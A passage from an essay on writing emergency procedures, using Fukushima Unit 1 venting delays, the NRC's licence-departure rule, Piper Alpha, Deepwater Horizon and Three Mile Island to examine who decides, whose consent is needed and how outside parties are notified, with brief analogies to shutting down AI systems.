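Preparing early has other drawbacks. The two operators who eventually opened the motor-operated valve at Unit 1 each received a radiation dose of about 25 millisieverts, a quarter of the emergency limit. They would have received that dose even if the crew had then decided not to vent. An open valve also leaves one fewer barrier against an accidental release.

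### Unit 1, hour by hour

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 automatically shut down the three reactors that were running at Fukushima Daiichi. It also cut off grid power, and diesel generators took over. Tsunami waves 14 to 15 metres high, well above the maximum of about 6 metres expected at the station, then flooded generators, switchgear and batteries. All three reactor cores overheated within days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. The accident displaced more than 140,000 people in Fukushima Prefecture and was rated level 7, the highest on the international scale for nuclear accidents. Only Chernobyl had previously received that rating.

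Unit 1 failed first. The times below come from TEPCO's investigation and from INPO's *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident* (2011).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **11 March** 14:46 | The earthquake strikes and the reactor shuts down. |
| 15:37 to 15:50 | Flooding cuts off all power, including the supply to the control-room instruments. Nothing is cooling the core. |
| After 16:36 | Staff begin to look for ways to vent without power. |
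| About 17:45 to 19:15 | According to later calculations, the core may emerge from the water and the fuel may begin to fail. |
| 20:50 to 21:23 | The prefecture tells residents within 2 kilometres to leave. The prime minister extends this to 3 kilometres and tells people out to 10 kilometres to stay indoors. |
| 21:51 | Radiation restricts access to the reactor building. |
| 23:50 | A small generator brings the containment pressure gauge back to life. It reads 600 kilopascals. |
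| **12 March** 0:06 | The station's general manager orders preparations for venting. |
| 1:30 | TEPCO approaches the government, which agrees. Head office tells the station to vent after a press conference planned for 3:00. |
| 2:30 | The pressure is 840 kilopascals. |
| About 3:00 | The press conference takes place, but nobody tells the crew to start. |
| 4:50 to 5:14 | Radiation rises at the site boundary and in the plant. Workers suspect that the containment is leaking. |
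| 5:44 | The prime minister extends the evacuation zone to 10 kilometres. |
| 6:50 | The industry minister orders TEPCO to vent. Some residents are still inside the zone. |
| 7:11 to 8:04 | The prime minister visits. At 8:03 the general manager sets the start of venting for about 9:00. |
| 9:03 to 9:15 | TEPCO confirms that Okuma's residents have left. Two operators open the motor-operated valve a quarter of the way by hand. |
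| About 9:30 | Two more operators set out for the small air-operated valve, and radiation turns them back. |
| 10:17 to 10:24 | The control room tries three times to open that valve remotely, using whatever air is left in the system. |
| 11:15 | Radiation outside has risen and fallen again, and the pressure is still high. Staff conclude that the venting has not worked. |
| 14:00 | Workers start a temporary compressor to open the large air-operated valve. |
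| 14:30 | The containment pressure falls. |
| 15:36 | Hydrogen explodes in the reactor building. |

The operators had planned the field work with some care. They formed three pairs, so that one person could work while the other held a flashlight and monitored the radiation. Only one pair could be out at a time, because there was no way to call them back. The estimated radiation near the small valve limited each person to 17 minutes, and their air tanks held enough for 20. These were sensible abort criteria, and the pair who reached them turned back, although one of the two had already received 106 millisieverts against a limit of 100. The control room then decided not to send the third pair. It had no alternative ready, and the emergency response centre only then began to work out how to supply the large valve with air.

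### What delayed the venting

Venting began 14 hours and 24 minutes after the order to prepare. The choice of trigger pressure explains almost none of that delay. Unit 1's design pressure was 428 kilopascals above atmospheric pressure, or about 530 in absolute terms, which is how the gauge measured it. The first reading of 600 was already past the point at which an American crew should have started. The general manager gave the order to prepare 16 minutes later, without waiting for the pressure to reach twice the design value. INPO describes the later reading of 840 as approximately twice the design pressure, but it was only about 1.7 times as high when both are measured above atmospheric pressure.

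TEPCO's investigators emphasise how much staff had to do after the press conference: estimate the radiation dose to the surrounding area, measure doses in the plant, work out the route and the order of the valves, and gather suits, air tanks and dosimeters. The investigators also examined whether the prime minister's visit had interfered, and found that preparations in the field continued during it.

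INPO's 2011 account attributes the venting delay to both the decision to complete the evacuation first and the radiation and equipment problems that followed, without estimating how much each contributed. According to the account, TEPCO's procedures required managers to know how the evacuation was going and to coordinate venting with local authorities, but not to wait until the evacuation was complete. Staff had usually read this as encouragement to check that everyone had left, so a requirement to stay informed became a hold point with no time limit.

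INPO's 2012 review cites the loss of power, the tsunami damage, high radiation and the lack of a procedure for operating the valves without electricity. But INPO deliberately excluded governmental factors, so the review cannot show that waiting for the evacuation was harmless.

The Investigation Committee found that TEPCO and its regulator had prepared badly for severe accidents, and that the off-site centre, where officials were meant to run the local response, had not functioned properly. TEPCO got its news of Okuma from an employee at the town hall. The committee also criticised TEPCO's internal inquiry for leaving contradictions between staff statements and physical evidence unresolved. These contradictions weaken the timeline somewhat, because INPO relied heavily on TEPCO's information, so its account is not independent of TEPCO's.

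With that caution, the clock times allow a rough division.

| Period on 12 March | Length | What happened | How much waiting for residents can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:06 to 1:30 | 1 h 24 min | TEPCO's president approved the venting, then the government agreed | None |
| 1:30 to 3:00 | 1 h 30 min | Head office waited for the press conference while operators planned | None |
| 3:00 to 9:04 | 6 h 4 min | Preparation and the evacuation of Okuma overlapped | Between about one hour and all of it |
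| 9:04 to 14:30 | 5 h 26 min | Radiation, missing power and missing air defeated several attempts | None directly |

Waiting for residents thus accounts for at most six hours, or about 42% of the delay. The lower estimate of one hour is a judgement. By 8:03 the general manager had fixed a start time, and TEPCO had tied it to the end of the evacuation, so the last hour looks like waiting. Before that, the crew was still doing work it would have had to do anyway. Some of this work was slow because the instructions were inadequate. Operators planned the valve sequence on a whiteboard with drawings, and workers entered a restricted office building during the aftershocks to look for valve manuals.

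Radiation, missing power and missing equipment account for at least the five and a half hours after 9:04, or 38%. Most of that time went on supplying air. After the second pair turned back at about 9:30, it took some four and a half hours to devise a method, find a compressor in a subcontractor's office, install it and switch it on. An instruction for opening the valve without power, and a compressor stored nearby, would have avoided much of this delay. Missing power had also caused delays before the decision, since the crew had no pressure reading for eight hours.

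The waiting may also have caused part of the later delay. If workers had gone to the valves at 3:00, they might have met less radiation and opened the small valve by hand. Nobody knows whether they would have, because a team sent to measure the radiation saw steam behind the door of the reactor building and shut the door again.

Even if the crew had insisted on evacuation, it need not have caused much delay. TEPCO prepared its preferred method during the wait and started on the fallback, the compressor, only after that method had failed. If the same four and a half hours of work on the compressor had begun at 3:00, it would have been ready by about 7:30. The work might have taken longer in the dark, but Okuma was not empty until an hour and a half later.

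Earlier venting would not have saved the core, which was probably damaged before anyone could read the pressure, but it might have helped the crew add water. According to INPO, the flow averaged less than 38 litres a minute in the early hours of pumping and about 190 once the pressure had dropped. But TEPCO's later analysis suggested that the fire engines could have delivered enough water even at high pressure. The effect of earlier venting on the explosion is harder to judge. High pressure probably forced hydrogen out through the containment's seals, but some hydrogen may have flowed back through the vent system.

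### Which rules hold, and where they collide

The Unit 1 case supports starting the warning and the preparation at the same time, and continuing the preparation up to the last step before anything is released. The crew should prepare the fallback along with the preferred method. If a step replaces something that still works, they should test the replacement first. Before committing, they should also preserve what the step will destroy, for example by copying an AI agent's logs before wiping its machines.

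The case also supports giving every hold point an end. This can be a clock time, but at Unit 1 the writer could have used the conditions that threatened to prevent venting. The crew could have waited for Okuma until the pressure approached the venting limit or radiation threatened to block the trip to the valves, whichever came first. The condition for releasing the hold should also stay fixed. Between the press conference and the minister's order, the evacuation zone grew from 3 to 10 kilometres, so "evacuation complete" came to cover a much larger area. A writer could instead require that people nearby have left and that those farther away are indoors, which was the government's instruction until 5:44.

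These rules conflict when delay raises the danger. Waiting for residents makes sense if they are safe from the gas until the crew opens the valve. At Unit 1, the containment may have been leaking since before 5:00. If so, people still in the area were already being exposed, possibly to gas that had not passed through the pool. The risk of a larger, uncontrolled release was also growing. Once there are signs of a leak, delaying venting protects residents much less, and the procedure should let the crew go ahead while officials are still warning people. The warning is still required, because someone who knows that gas is coming can at least go indoors.

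Early preparation can conflict with the safety of the workers. Each trip to a valve uses up part of their radiation allowance, and a crew that uses it up too soon may have nobody left to send when the valve has to open. Yet if radiation is rising, making the same trip later will expose workers to a higher dose. The sensible order depends on whether the chance that venting will prove unnecessary is changing faster than the dose on the route. A crew can estimate this only if somebody keeps measuring the radiation while they wait.

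Independent checks also take time and need a working telephone. At Unit 1, the person asked to check might have had even less information than the operator, because the emergency response centre's data display had failed. A writer can limit the check to one question that someone can answer from a distance, such as "What will cool the core once this valve is shut?" If nobody answers within a few minutes, the crew should stop waiting and make the choice that keeps more options open. For the isolation condenser, that meant leaving the valve open, because a condenser that might be working was better than no cooling. For a containment close to its limit, it would mean venting.

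## Who may decide, and whose permission is needed

After a crew has prepared the valves and warned the neighbours, somebody still has to order the last step. At Fukushima Unit 1, the station's general manager, the company's president and the prime minister all had a say in the decision to vent. A procedure writer can settle questions of authority beforehand by writing down who decides and, separately, whose agreement that person needs.

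### What a grant of authority contains

The procedure should assign the decision to a role rather than a named person, who may be asleep, injured or out of reach. Only one person should hold that role at a time, as with "the shift supervisor", because the members of a group such as "senior management" may each wait for another to decide. The role also needs a deputy and a clear condition for when the deputy takes over, such as five minutes without an answer, so that the deputy doesn't lose time working out whether the supervisor is still in charge.

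Emergency authority also needs limits. A supervisor might have authority to vent but not to send workers out beyond their radiation limit, or to isolate an AI system but not to erase its weights. Whoever holds the authority needs protection, since people hesitate when an employer or regulator may later punish them for something they can't undo. That protection has to cover anyone who acted reasonably on the information they had, even if the result was bad or the step proved unnecessary, because nobody knows the result when deciding.

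Someone who may take a step without permission may still need to tell colleagues what happened. In its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), TEPCO defends the operators who shut down Unit 3's steam-driven pump before checking that its replacement would work. It argues that the shift supervisor had the authority to order the shutdown without asking the station's emergency response centre. But when the relief valves failed to open, about an hour passed before the centre as a whole knew. TEPCO maintains that the delay made no difference, because staff were already trying other ways to get water into the reactor. Even so, a procedure can leave such a decision with the supervisor and still require a call to the centre as soon as the replacement fails.

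### Departing from a reactor's licence

US nuclear law grants emergency authority in short, unusually clear terms. Every reactor licence comes with technical specifications, which set limits on how the plant may run and often prescribe what operators must do when equipment fails. Until 1983, a plant could not lawfully depart from them under any circumstances.

During the Three Mile Island accident, operators needed to shut off the accumulators, tanks that use compressed nitrogen to push water into the core, to keep the nitrogen from entering too. The technical specifications prohibited this while the reactor was still at substantial pressure, because nobody had foreseen the need. In its proposal for a new rule, the NRC (1982) also gave the example of a routine equipment test that might fall due during an emergency and distract the crew or put a pump they needed out of use. The agency wrote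 that plants were "understandably reluctant" to break their licences, so strict compliance could get in the way of protecting the public.

The resulting power is in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.54, paragraphs (x) and (y). The conditions below follow the current text in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of the Code.

| Condition | What it means for the crew |
|---|---|
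| The action is reasonable. | The crew needs a defensible reason, given what is happening at the plant. |
| It departs from a licence condition or a technical specification. | The power covers nothing else. It does not override other laws or the rights of neighbours. |
| There is an emergency. | Wanting to avoid an inconvenient shutdown is not enough. |
| The action is immediately needed. | If there is time for the NRC to amend the licence, the plant has to ask. |
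| It protects public health and safety. | Saving money or equipment does not count by itself. |
| Nothing within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. | The crew has to consider the permitted options but need not search for every possible one. |
| A licensed senior operator, at least, approves before the action. | An ordinary reactor operator cannot depart from the licence alone. |

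The words "immediately apparent" give the crew considerable protection. An engineer with a week to study the accident may well find a lawful alternative, but the crew still complied with the rule if nobody could readily see it at the time. The NRC also stated in 1982 that it expected to disagree with some decisions without punishing them, and that it would take enforcement action only if a departure was unreasonable in all the circumstances of the emergency.

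Much still depends on what people consider reasonable. The NRC acknowledged that its draft gave little guidance on when a plant could depart from its licence or how agency staff should judge a departure afterwards, and it asked for public comment on both. But a more precise rule would have had to list the emergencies in advance, and this one is meant for emergencies that nobody has foreseen well enough to list.

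The rule also permits action without requiring it, so it cannot serve as a trigger. At Davis-Besse, the supervisor did not need the rule because his own procedure already required him to start feed-and-bleed cooling.

### The lowest rank that may approve

A senior operator holds an NRC licence to direct the people at the controls. NRC commissioner Gilinsky argued in 1982 that a senior operator should make the decision, because ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons behind the technical specifications.

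The phrase "as a minimum" in paragraph (y) later caused confusion. In 2004 NRC staff approved an industry template for security plans that required a plant's highest-ranking official, such as its emergency director, to get a senior operator's approval before departing from the licence. Some people in the industry doubted that this matched the rule. The NRC explained in a draft notice, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), that the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior company staff are available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither a senior operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement. A plant may choose to require both approvals.

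This answers the legal question but leaves practical problems. During an emergency, the decision can move from a trained person in the control room to a manager who has never held an operator's licence. It also isn't obvious whether a director on a bad telephone line counts as "available". A plant's procedure can deal with this by keeping the decision with the senior operator until a named superior says, "I am taking this decision," and the operator confirms it. Until then, the superior can offer advice, which the operator is free to ignore.

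Part 53, the NRC's newer rules for commercial reactors, grants the same power. At some of these plants, a "generally licensed reactor operator" may give the approval instead of a senior operator, according to the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, current to July 2026.

### Telling the regulator without waiting for it

After Three Mile Island, an NRC review group recommended that a plant be required to get the agreement of the most senior NRC official available before departing from its licence. The agency decided against this because agreement would in effect amend the licence without the normal amendment procedure, and the NRC official on site might not be qualified to judge the plan. The agency also thought that asking for its agreement would tend to shift "the burden of safety" from the company to the regulator. Utility Workers Union of America, Local 1-2 (1982) wrote in support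 of letting plants depart from their licences in an emergency.

The NRC asked to be informed. Under the 1982 draft, a plant had to telephone the agency's operations centre before acting if time allowed, and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards. Today paragraph (z) of the same section requires immediate notice of the events listed in a separate reporting rule. A departure under paragraph (x) is a separate category in the NRC's reporting guidelines, and the rules provide for a written report within 60 days.

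A supervisor who calls the NRC may go ahead after hearing the agency's view, if anyone there has one, and may also go ahead if nobody answers. If the rule required the agency's agreement, an unanswered call would have the same effect as a refusal. The call still has some influence on the supervisor, because he has to describe his plan to a stranger who may later ask him to justify it in writing.

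The NRC does make plants wait for its decision when following the licence to the letter would force a shutdown that brings no safety benefit. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes how the agency may then choose not to enforce the requirement. If its answer comes late, the plant shuts down unnecessarily, which is expensive but safe. In an emergency, a late answer could lead to deaths. This suggests a general test for when to require consent, based on what happens if the reply never comes.

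### The order to stop the seawater

TEPCO formally gave Masao Yoshida, the general manager of its Fukushima Daiichi station, authority to draw up the emergency plan and carry it out. The company's president led a second response centre in Tokyo, whose job was to send people and equipment. In practice, the station sought approval for important decisions over a permanent video link between the two centres. At around noon on 12 March, Yoshida ordered preparations to pump seawater into Unit 1, and the president approved.

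At about 18:05, staff heard over the video link that the industry minister had used his legal powers to order the injection of seawater. Around the same time, the prime minister, Naoto Kan, was holding a briefing on the subject. He wanted an assurance that seawater would not cause recriticality, a restart of the nuclear chain reaction. Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO figure, was there because Kan had asked the company for people who could explain conditions at the plant. TEPCO sent four, according to *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, part of the Investigation Committee's final report. Kan was not satisfied, and those present agreed to prepare a second briefing.

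Seawater injection began at 19:04, and TEPCO told the nuclear safety agency two minutes later. At 19:25 a TEPCO employee at the prime minister's office reported that Kan had not yet approved it. Head office consulted the station, and they decided to suspend the injection.

In TEPCO's account, Kan had asked questions and demanded assurances, but it was Takekuro who felt that the company should not continue until it had convinced Kan. Head office agreed because it didn't want to damage its relations with a government whose help it would need again, and because it expected the pause to be short. It thus treated the lack of approval as a refusal, although a minister had already ordered the company to go ahead.

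The seawater kept flowing throughout. The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011) reports that Yoshida warned workers to ignore the order to stop it before he gave that order. The search for permission therefore did not delay the seawater. The earlier delay came mainly from the explosion, which left radioactive debris that workers had to clear before they could lay hoses again. TEPCO denies that it hesitated to use seawater in order to protect the reactor from salt. It has an obvious interest in denying this, but the timing of events that afternoon is consistent with the denial.

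Some people criticised Yoshida for acting alone, and others credited him with preventing something worse. Either way, a procedure can't rely on the person in charge to disobey. Another manager might have obeyed, and the reactor would have lost its water while officials prepared a briefing. Yoshida's pretence could also have misled the people deliberating in Tokyo, because anyone who heard only the order would have believed that the pumping had stopped.

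TEPCO concluded that head office had put an outsider's opinion above the judgement of the person responsible, and that in future head office should support the station without interfering. That lesson is convenient for a company under attack, and a little too general, because head office will always have to talk to the government. The more specific fault was that a liaison officer, sent to explain the plant, relayed what amounted to a veto when nobody had issued one. A procedure could let liaison officers pass questions and facts in both directions but bar them from passing on an instruction unless they can name who gave it.

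### Neighbours who kept pumping

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform that Occidental operated in the British North Sea. On 6 July 1988, gas escaped from pipework under maintenance and exploded at about 22:00. The disaster killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990.

Two other platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan, sent their oil ashore through a pipeline system they shared with Piper. While they kept pumping, the pressure could drive oil back towards the broken pipework and feed the fire. Under a 1971 British law, each platform's offshore installation manager was responsible for safety on board and could take whatever measures an emergency required. Neither manager needed anyone's permission to stop production.

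They carried on anyway. Claymore's manager kept the oil flowing while he tried to contact Piper and consulted the company's managers in Aberdeen, even though a colleague urged him to shut down. Claymore stopped production about an hour after the first explosion. Cullen found both managers badly prepared for an emergency on another platform connected to their own.

It is hard to say how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved. The first of Piper's large gas pipelines burst at about 22:20. The neighbouring platforms would have had to shut down within minutes to have any chance of preventing that, and some of the oil already in the line would have drained into the fire anyway. Piper also had serious failings of its own. Its crew had switched the fire pumps to manual control to protect divers, and its manager never organised an escape.

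The manager of a neighbouring platform had full legal authority to shut it down, but he telephoned his superiors in Aberdeen anyway. Using that authority meant stopping a healthy platform, at great cost to his employer, because of a fire he could see only from a distance. Repeating in the manual that he had full authority would probably not have changed much. He lacked an instruction that made shutting down a duty, such as "Stop exporting oil as soon as a connected platform sends a mayday or stops answering." Piper's first distress call went out within minutes of the explosion, so under such a rule he would not have needed to ask Aberdeen.

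### Two commanders on the Deepwater Horizon

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig that BP had hired to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers. The rig had an emergency disconnect system for such a case. Pressing a button was meant to make steel blades cut the drill pipe and seal the well, and then detach the rig so it could move away. The crew could not rejoin a severed pipe, and returning to the well would have been slow and expensive.

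Since the rig was also a ship, it had both a captain and an offshore installation manager. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well. The captain was in charge when it was under way or in an emergency, and the rig's operations manual required a handover between them. So while the rig was attached to a well, who was in charge depended on whether an emergency had begun, and people were likely to disagree about that at the start of one.

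Drilling mud began to spill onto the rig floor at about 21:40, and the first explosion came at about 21:49. The supervisor responsible for the equipment on the seabed pressed the disconnect button at about 21:56. He later testified that the captain had at first told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. The installation manager, who had been injured in the explosion, was still making his way to the bridge. In 2011, US Coast Guard investigators criticised the divided command but could not establish why the captain had reacted as he did. The possible reasons they considered were indecision, poor training on the disconnect system and a failure to carry out the handover.

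The confusion over command can explain only the last seven of those 16 minutes. In the first nine, the decision was the drilling crew's, under their well-control handbook. The chief counsel of the presidential commission on the spill, who also reported in 2011, examined that handbook, which Transocean had written. It required the crew to close a device called the diverter and send the flow overboard if gas was expanding rapidly in the riser, the pipe between the well and the rig, but it left them to judge what counted as "rapidly". They instead sent the flow to a separator built for much smaller amounts of gas. The flow overwhelmed the separator, and gas spread across the rig. Sending the flow overboard would have polluted the sea with oil-based mud. Nobody can establish whether that deterred the crew or whether they didn't realise how bad things were, because the men on the drill floor died.

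It is also unclear whether a faster decision on the bridge would have helped. When the supervisor pressed the button, the rig stayed attached to the well, probably because the explosions had already damaged the cables to the seabed. Pressing it before 21:49 might have worked, though a later examination showed that the blades had failed to seal off a bent drill pipe. A better rule on command would therefore have removed one delay, but the accident had several causes that were each sufficient. The rule would still have been easy to write: either commander or the supervisor at the panel could disconnect the rig, and nobody could forbid it after an explosion.

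### The case for leaving it to the operator

All three accidents support giving the people on the spot sole authority. They can see the plant, they know what their equipment will do, and they don't need a briefing first. Kan's question about recriticality was reasonable for a prime minister to ask, but he asked it while workers were laying new hoses and a damaged reactor needed water. Sole authority also makes clear who is responsible. The NRC worried about giving its own agreement because a company that shares a decision with its regulator can also share the blame, and may wait for the regulator next time.

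Operators also have reasons to wait that have nothing to do with safety. Occidental would have lost production by stopping Claymore. TEPCO's delay before the accident is harder to excuse, because the company had years to think. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* recounts that a calculation in the spring of 2008 showed a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach Fukushima Daiichi, where the ground was 10 metres above sea level. The company's civil engineers wanted to strengthen the defences. That July a senior executive put the matter off until a professional society had studied it, and in 2009 the company turned down the engineers' proposal for a joint team. In its 2012 report, TEPCO still described the calculated wave as unrealistic.

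Masao Yoshida headed the department that oversaw those engineers. A colleague told prosecutors that Yoshida had at least not favoured building for a wave of that height. So the manager who kept the water flowing in 2011 had earlier been unenthusiastic about a precaution that might have made this unnecessary. He had good local knowledge both times, but the danger was more distant the first time and acting on it would have cost more money. A rule that trusts operators because they know their plant does not account for those differences.

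Another objection is that expertise does not make these decisions legitimate. A senior operator's licence certifies that someone can run a reactor but gives them no mandate to decide which town the gas should drift over, or whether a farmer's land should flood so that a city stays dry. Even an unselfish expert would be imposing a risk on people who had never agreed to it.

### What outsiders can control, and when

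Outside control is difficult because outsiders usually learn about the plant from the operator. The incident commander at East Palestine, for instance, relied on the railway and its contractors for much of what he knew.

Something similar happened to Kan on the night of 14 March, when Unit 2 was deteriorating and about 700 people were still at the station. TEPCO maintains that it only planned to move out people it didn't need for emergency work. Kan told parliament that he had heard of the plan through a minister, after a TEPCO official had described it. Before dawn he summoned the company's president and asked whether TEPCO was withdrawing. The president said it was not. Kan then went to TEPCO's head office and angrily forbade a full withdrawal. About 70 people remained at the station. If TEPCO had meant to abandon the site, its duty to its staff would have conflicted with the safety of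 everyone nearby, and a prime minister would have had the right to intervene. By TEPCO's account, nobody had proposed a full withdrawal. An outsider who holds a veto needs a direct line to the person in charge, and preferably some independent information.

When a decision is made matters more than who has the higher rank. The tsunami defences could be debated for months, and an outside body could have overruled TEPCO without making any emergency worse. Before an emergency, when delay does little harm, officials and residents can likewise contest triggers, evacuation distances and the amount of gas a town might have to accept. By the time a crew is at the valve, it should be carrying out a decision that others have already helped to make. This also partly answers the objection about legitimacy, because the operator's power then comes from a public rule that limits it.

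Prior agreement can't cover every emergency, but an authority can keep some control over the rest, as another paragraph of the US rule shows. Paragraph (dd) of section 50.54 applies in a national security emergency. The country's leadership designates an objective through the NRC, and the plant may take reasonable action outside its licence to meet it if no action within the licence that would do so is immediately apparent. A prefecture could likewise decide who must leave before a release, and let the crew choose which valve to open and when. Drafters of the proposed government powers to shut down AI systems could also have the government set the objective and let the operator choose how to meet it.

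For seawater injection at Unit 1, such an arrangement might have read: "The general manager decides when to inject seawater. If he does not answer within five minutes, the deputy on duty decides. Tell head office and the nuclear safety agency at once, but do not wait for a reply. Only the prime minister or the industry minister may order the injection to stop, by speaking directly to the person in charge, who will record the order and the reason. A question, or the absence of approval, is not an order to stop. The company will not discipline anyone who acts reasonably under this instruction."

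Kan could still have stopped the water under this wording, but only by giving the order himself to someone who could tell him what stopping it would do to the reactor.

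## What outside parties must be told, asked or allowed to decide

Many emergency procedures tell a crew to "coordinate with the authorities" before taking a step that affects them. That instruction is too vague to follow, because it could mean informing the mayor, asking her opinion, or waiting for her agreement. TEPCO's procedures asked managers to coordinate venting with local authorities, and at Fukushima Unit 1 this led them to wait until the last residents of Okuma had evacuated. A less cautious manager could have followed the same instruction by faxing the town hall and then opening the valve.

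The writer has to decide, for each outside party, whether the crew must notify it, consult it or get its consent. Before venting gas, for example, a crew might have to tell the nearby towns, ask a forecaster where the wind will carry it, and get the national government's agreement. If the procedure uses one word for all three, a nervous crew will treat every call as a request for permission.

| | Notify | Consult | Obtain consent |
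|---|---|---|---|
| **Content of the message** | What has happened, what the crew will do and when, what the outsider should do, and when the next call will come | The same facts, a question the outsider can answer, and what the crew will do if it hears nothing | The exact action, its limits, the harm the crew expects, and how long the consent will last |
| **Deadline** | A fixed time after the trigger | Early enough for the answer to change the decision | Before the latest safe start |
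| **Confirmation** | A named person repeats the message back | The person deciding hears the answer, including any disagreement | Someone with the authority to agree says yes to that action, and both sides write it down |
| **No-reply rule** | Go ahead, and keep trying by another route | Decide at the stated time and record the attempts | Stop, or act without an answer, as the procedure specifies |

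The last entry in the table, how to treat silence, takes the most thought. The writer can link the rule to the hazard. For example, a crew might have to treat silence as a refusal while the containment pressure is well below its limit, but be free to vent without an answer once the pressure gets close. If silence always counts as refusal, an earthquake that cuts the telephone lines can block the step, and if it always counts as agreement, the crew has only notified the outsider and waited.

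### Emergency action levels at American nuclear plants

US nuclear plants mostly notify outside parties, and they decide in advance what will prompt the notification. Each plant has a list of emergency action levels, which are triggers for declaring an emergency, such as a certain pressure in the containment or radiation level outside the plant. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50*, the company must agree the first list with state and local authorities and get the NRC's approval, then review it with those authorities every year. Local officials can dispute the thresholds during these discussions without delaying an emergency response.

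Each level belongs to one of four emergency classes. The lowest, a notification of unusual event, covers a possible loss of safety at the plant. The next, an alert, is more serious. In a site area emergency, systems that protect the public have failed or probably will. In a general emergency, the core is melting or badly damaged, or soon will be, and the containment may fail.

The deadlines below are in force as of summer 2026. The two for notifying the NRC come from *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

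| Starting point | Time allowed | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Operators have readings beyond an emergency action level | 15 minutes | The plant assesses, classifies and declares the emergency |
| Declaration | 15 minutes | The plant notifies state and local agencies |
| Officials learn that the public needs urgent warning | About 15 minutes | Nearly everyone in the surrounding emergency zone receives a first alert |
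| Declaration | Immediately after the state and local calls, and within one hour | The plant notifies the NRC |
| Declaration of an alert or anything higher | As soon as possible, and within one hour | The plant starts sending its data to the NRC automatically |

At a large nuclear plant, the emergency zone reaches about 10 miles. The warning system is designed to alert people there within 15 minutes, but officials may take longer if the situation allows. The plant calls state and local agencies before the NRC because those agencies are the ones that can get people indoors or out of the area. These deadlines are much shorter than those in recent AI laws, which allow hours or days.

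If every stage takes its full 15 minutes, residents may hear the first alert 45 minutes after the readings reached the control room, even if officials decide instantly. That is longer than the 37 minutes Babcock & Wilcox calculated it would take for the core at Davis-Besse to start emerging from the water. Damage to the core does not immediately release gas outside, so residents might still get the warning in time. But a crew can't count on finishing every call before it has to act.

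The Code of Federal Regulations allows a plant to take whatever action it considers necessary to protect the public before declaring an emergency, as long as the delay doesn't deny state and local authorities the chance to take their own measures. It also bars plants from treating the 15 minutes as a "grace period to attempt to restore plant conditions". The supervisor at Davis-Besse, who expected feedwater at any moment, would have been strongly tempted to use them that way.

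The company running a plant recommends whether residents should shelter or leave, but public officials decide. The company bases its recommendation partly on estimates of how long each part of the zone would take to evacuate. It updates these estimates after every census, and sooner if the local population grows enough to slow an evacuation significantly. It must also give the estimates to the officials, who can then judge whether people would still be on the roads when the gas arrived. The emergency plan lists the titles of the officials who can order an evacuation, so nobody has to work out during the accident whom to call.

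To keep people free to make the calls, the plant must also show by analysis that no one on shift has emergency duties that would interfere with their other duties in the plan. It must put one coordinator in charge of exchanging information with outside authorities. If the NRC's dedicated telephone system fails, staff use an ordinary line or anything else that works. After the first call, they must immediately report worsening conditions, the results of protective measures and any plant behaviour they don't understand. The NRC can ask them to keep a line open throughout. A departure from the licence under section 50.54(x) also requires a call within an hour, unless the plant has already reported it as part of an emergency.

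Much of the rule concerns capability, such as working telephones and trained staff. It can't guarantee that a particular county official will answer the phone or know what to do with a recommendation.

### Repeating a message back

A message can arrive within 15 minutes and still be wrong, so control rooms use repeat-back. The sender gives the message, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects the repetition. If a caller reports 15 millirem per hour at the north gate and the receiver repeats "five-zero millirem per hour, north gate", the caller can correct the number before anyone acts on it. A reply of "understood" would not reveal the mistake. Staff often say digits separately to prevent such errors.

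Repeat-back takes a few seconds for a short message. The sender needs to break a long message into parts, because few people can repeat six facts accurately under stress. Repeat-back also checks only the exchange between two people. If a message passes through four people, the last one cannot tell whether the second left something out. Sending everyone the same written form and the original sender's telephone number can reduce this risk.

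But repeat-back doesn't reveal what the sender never said, as the NRC's experience at Three Mile Island shows.

### The evacuation advice of 30 March 1979

Two days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, staff were moving radioactive gas between tanks and knew that some would leak. At about 8:00, a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem per hour about 130 feet above the vent stack. A person exposed to that rate at ground level would receive about four times the usual yearly dose from natural sources in one hour. The reading was a much weaker indication of the danger to residents because the crew took it in the open air above the stack.

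NRC officials at headquarters in Maryland had heard that the plant's waste gas decay tanks, which hold gas while it becomes less radioactive, were full and releasing their contents. One official calculated that this might expose people outside the plant to 1,200 millirem per hour. Moments later someone passed on the helicopter's reading, which was the same figure. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found later that year that the officials took the reading as confirmation because they didn't know where the helicopter had been. They learned only afterwards that the report of full tanks was wrong and that the gas had come from somewhere else.

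*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, describes how the evacuation advice was passed on. Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, told a colleague named Collins to inform Pennsylvania that the agency's senior staff recommended an evacuation. Collins telephoned Oran Henderson, who ran the state's emergency agency, and recommended evacuating people out to 10 miles downwind, a distance Collins had apparently chosen himself. Henderson called the lieutenant governor, who promised to call Governor Richard Thornburgh. Local officials began preparing, and a county emergency director warned on the radio that an evacuation order might be coming.

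Thomas Gerusky, the head of the state's radiation bureau, already knew of the 1,200 millirem reading. He telephoned an NRC official at the plant, who strengthened his view that nobody needed to leave, and then went to the governor's office because he couldn't get through by telephone. Shortly after 10:00, Governor Thornburgh spoke to the NRC's chairman, who told him that no immediate evacuation was necessary but suggested that people downwind stay indoors for a while. The governor advised everyone within 10 miles to do so. Soon after midday he also advised pregnant women and small children within 5 miles to leave.

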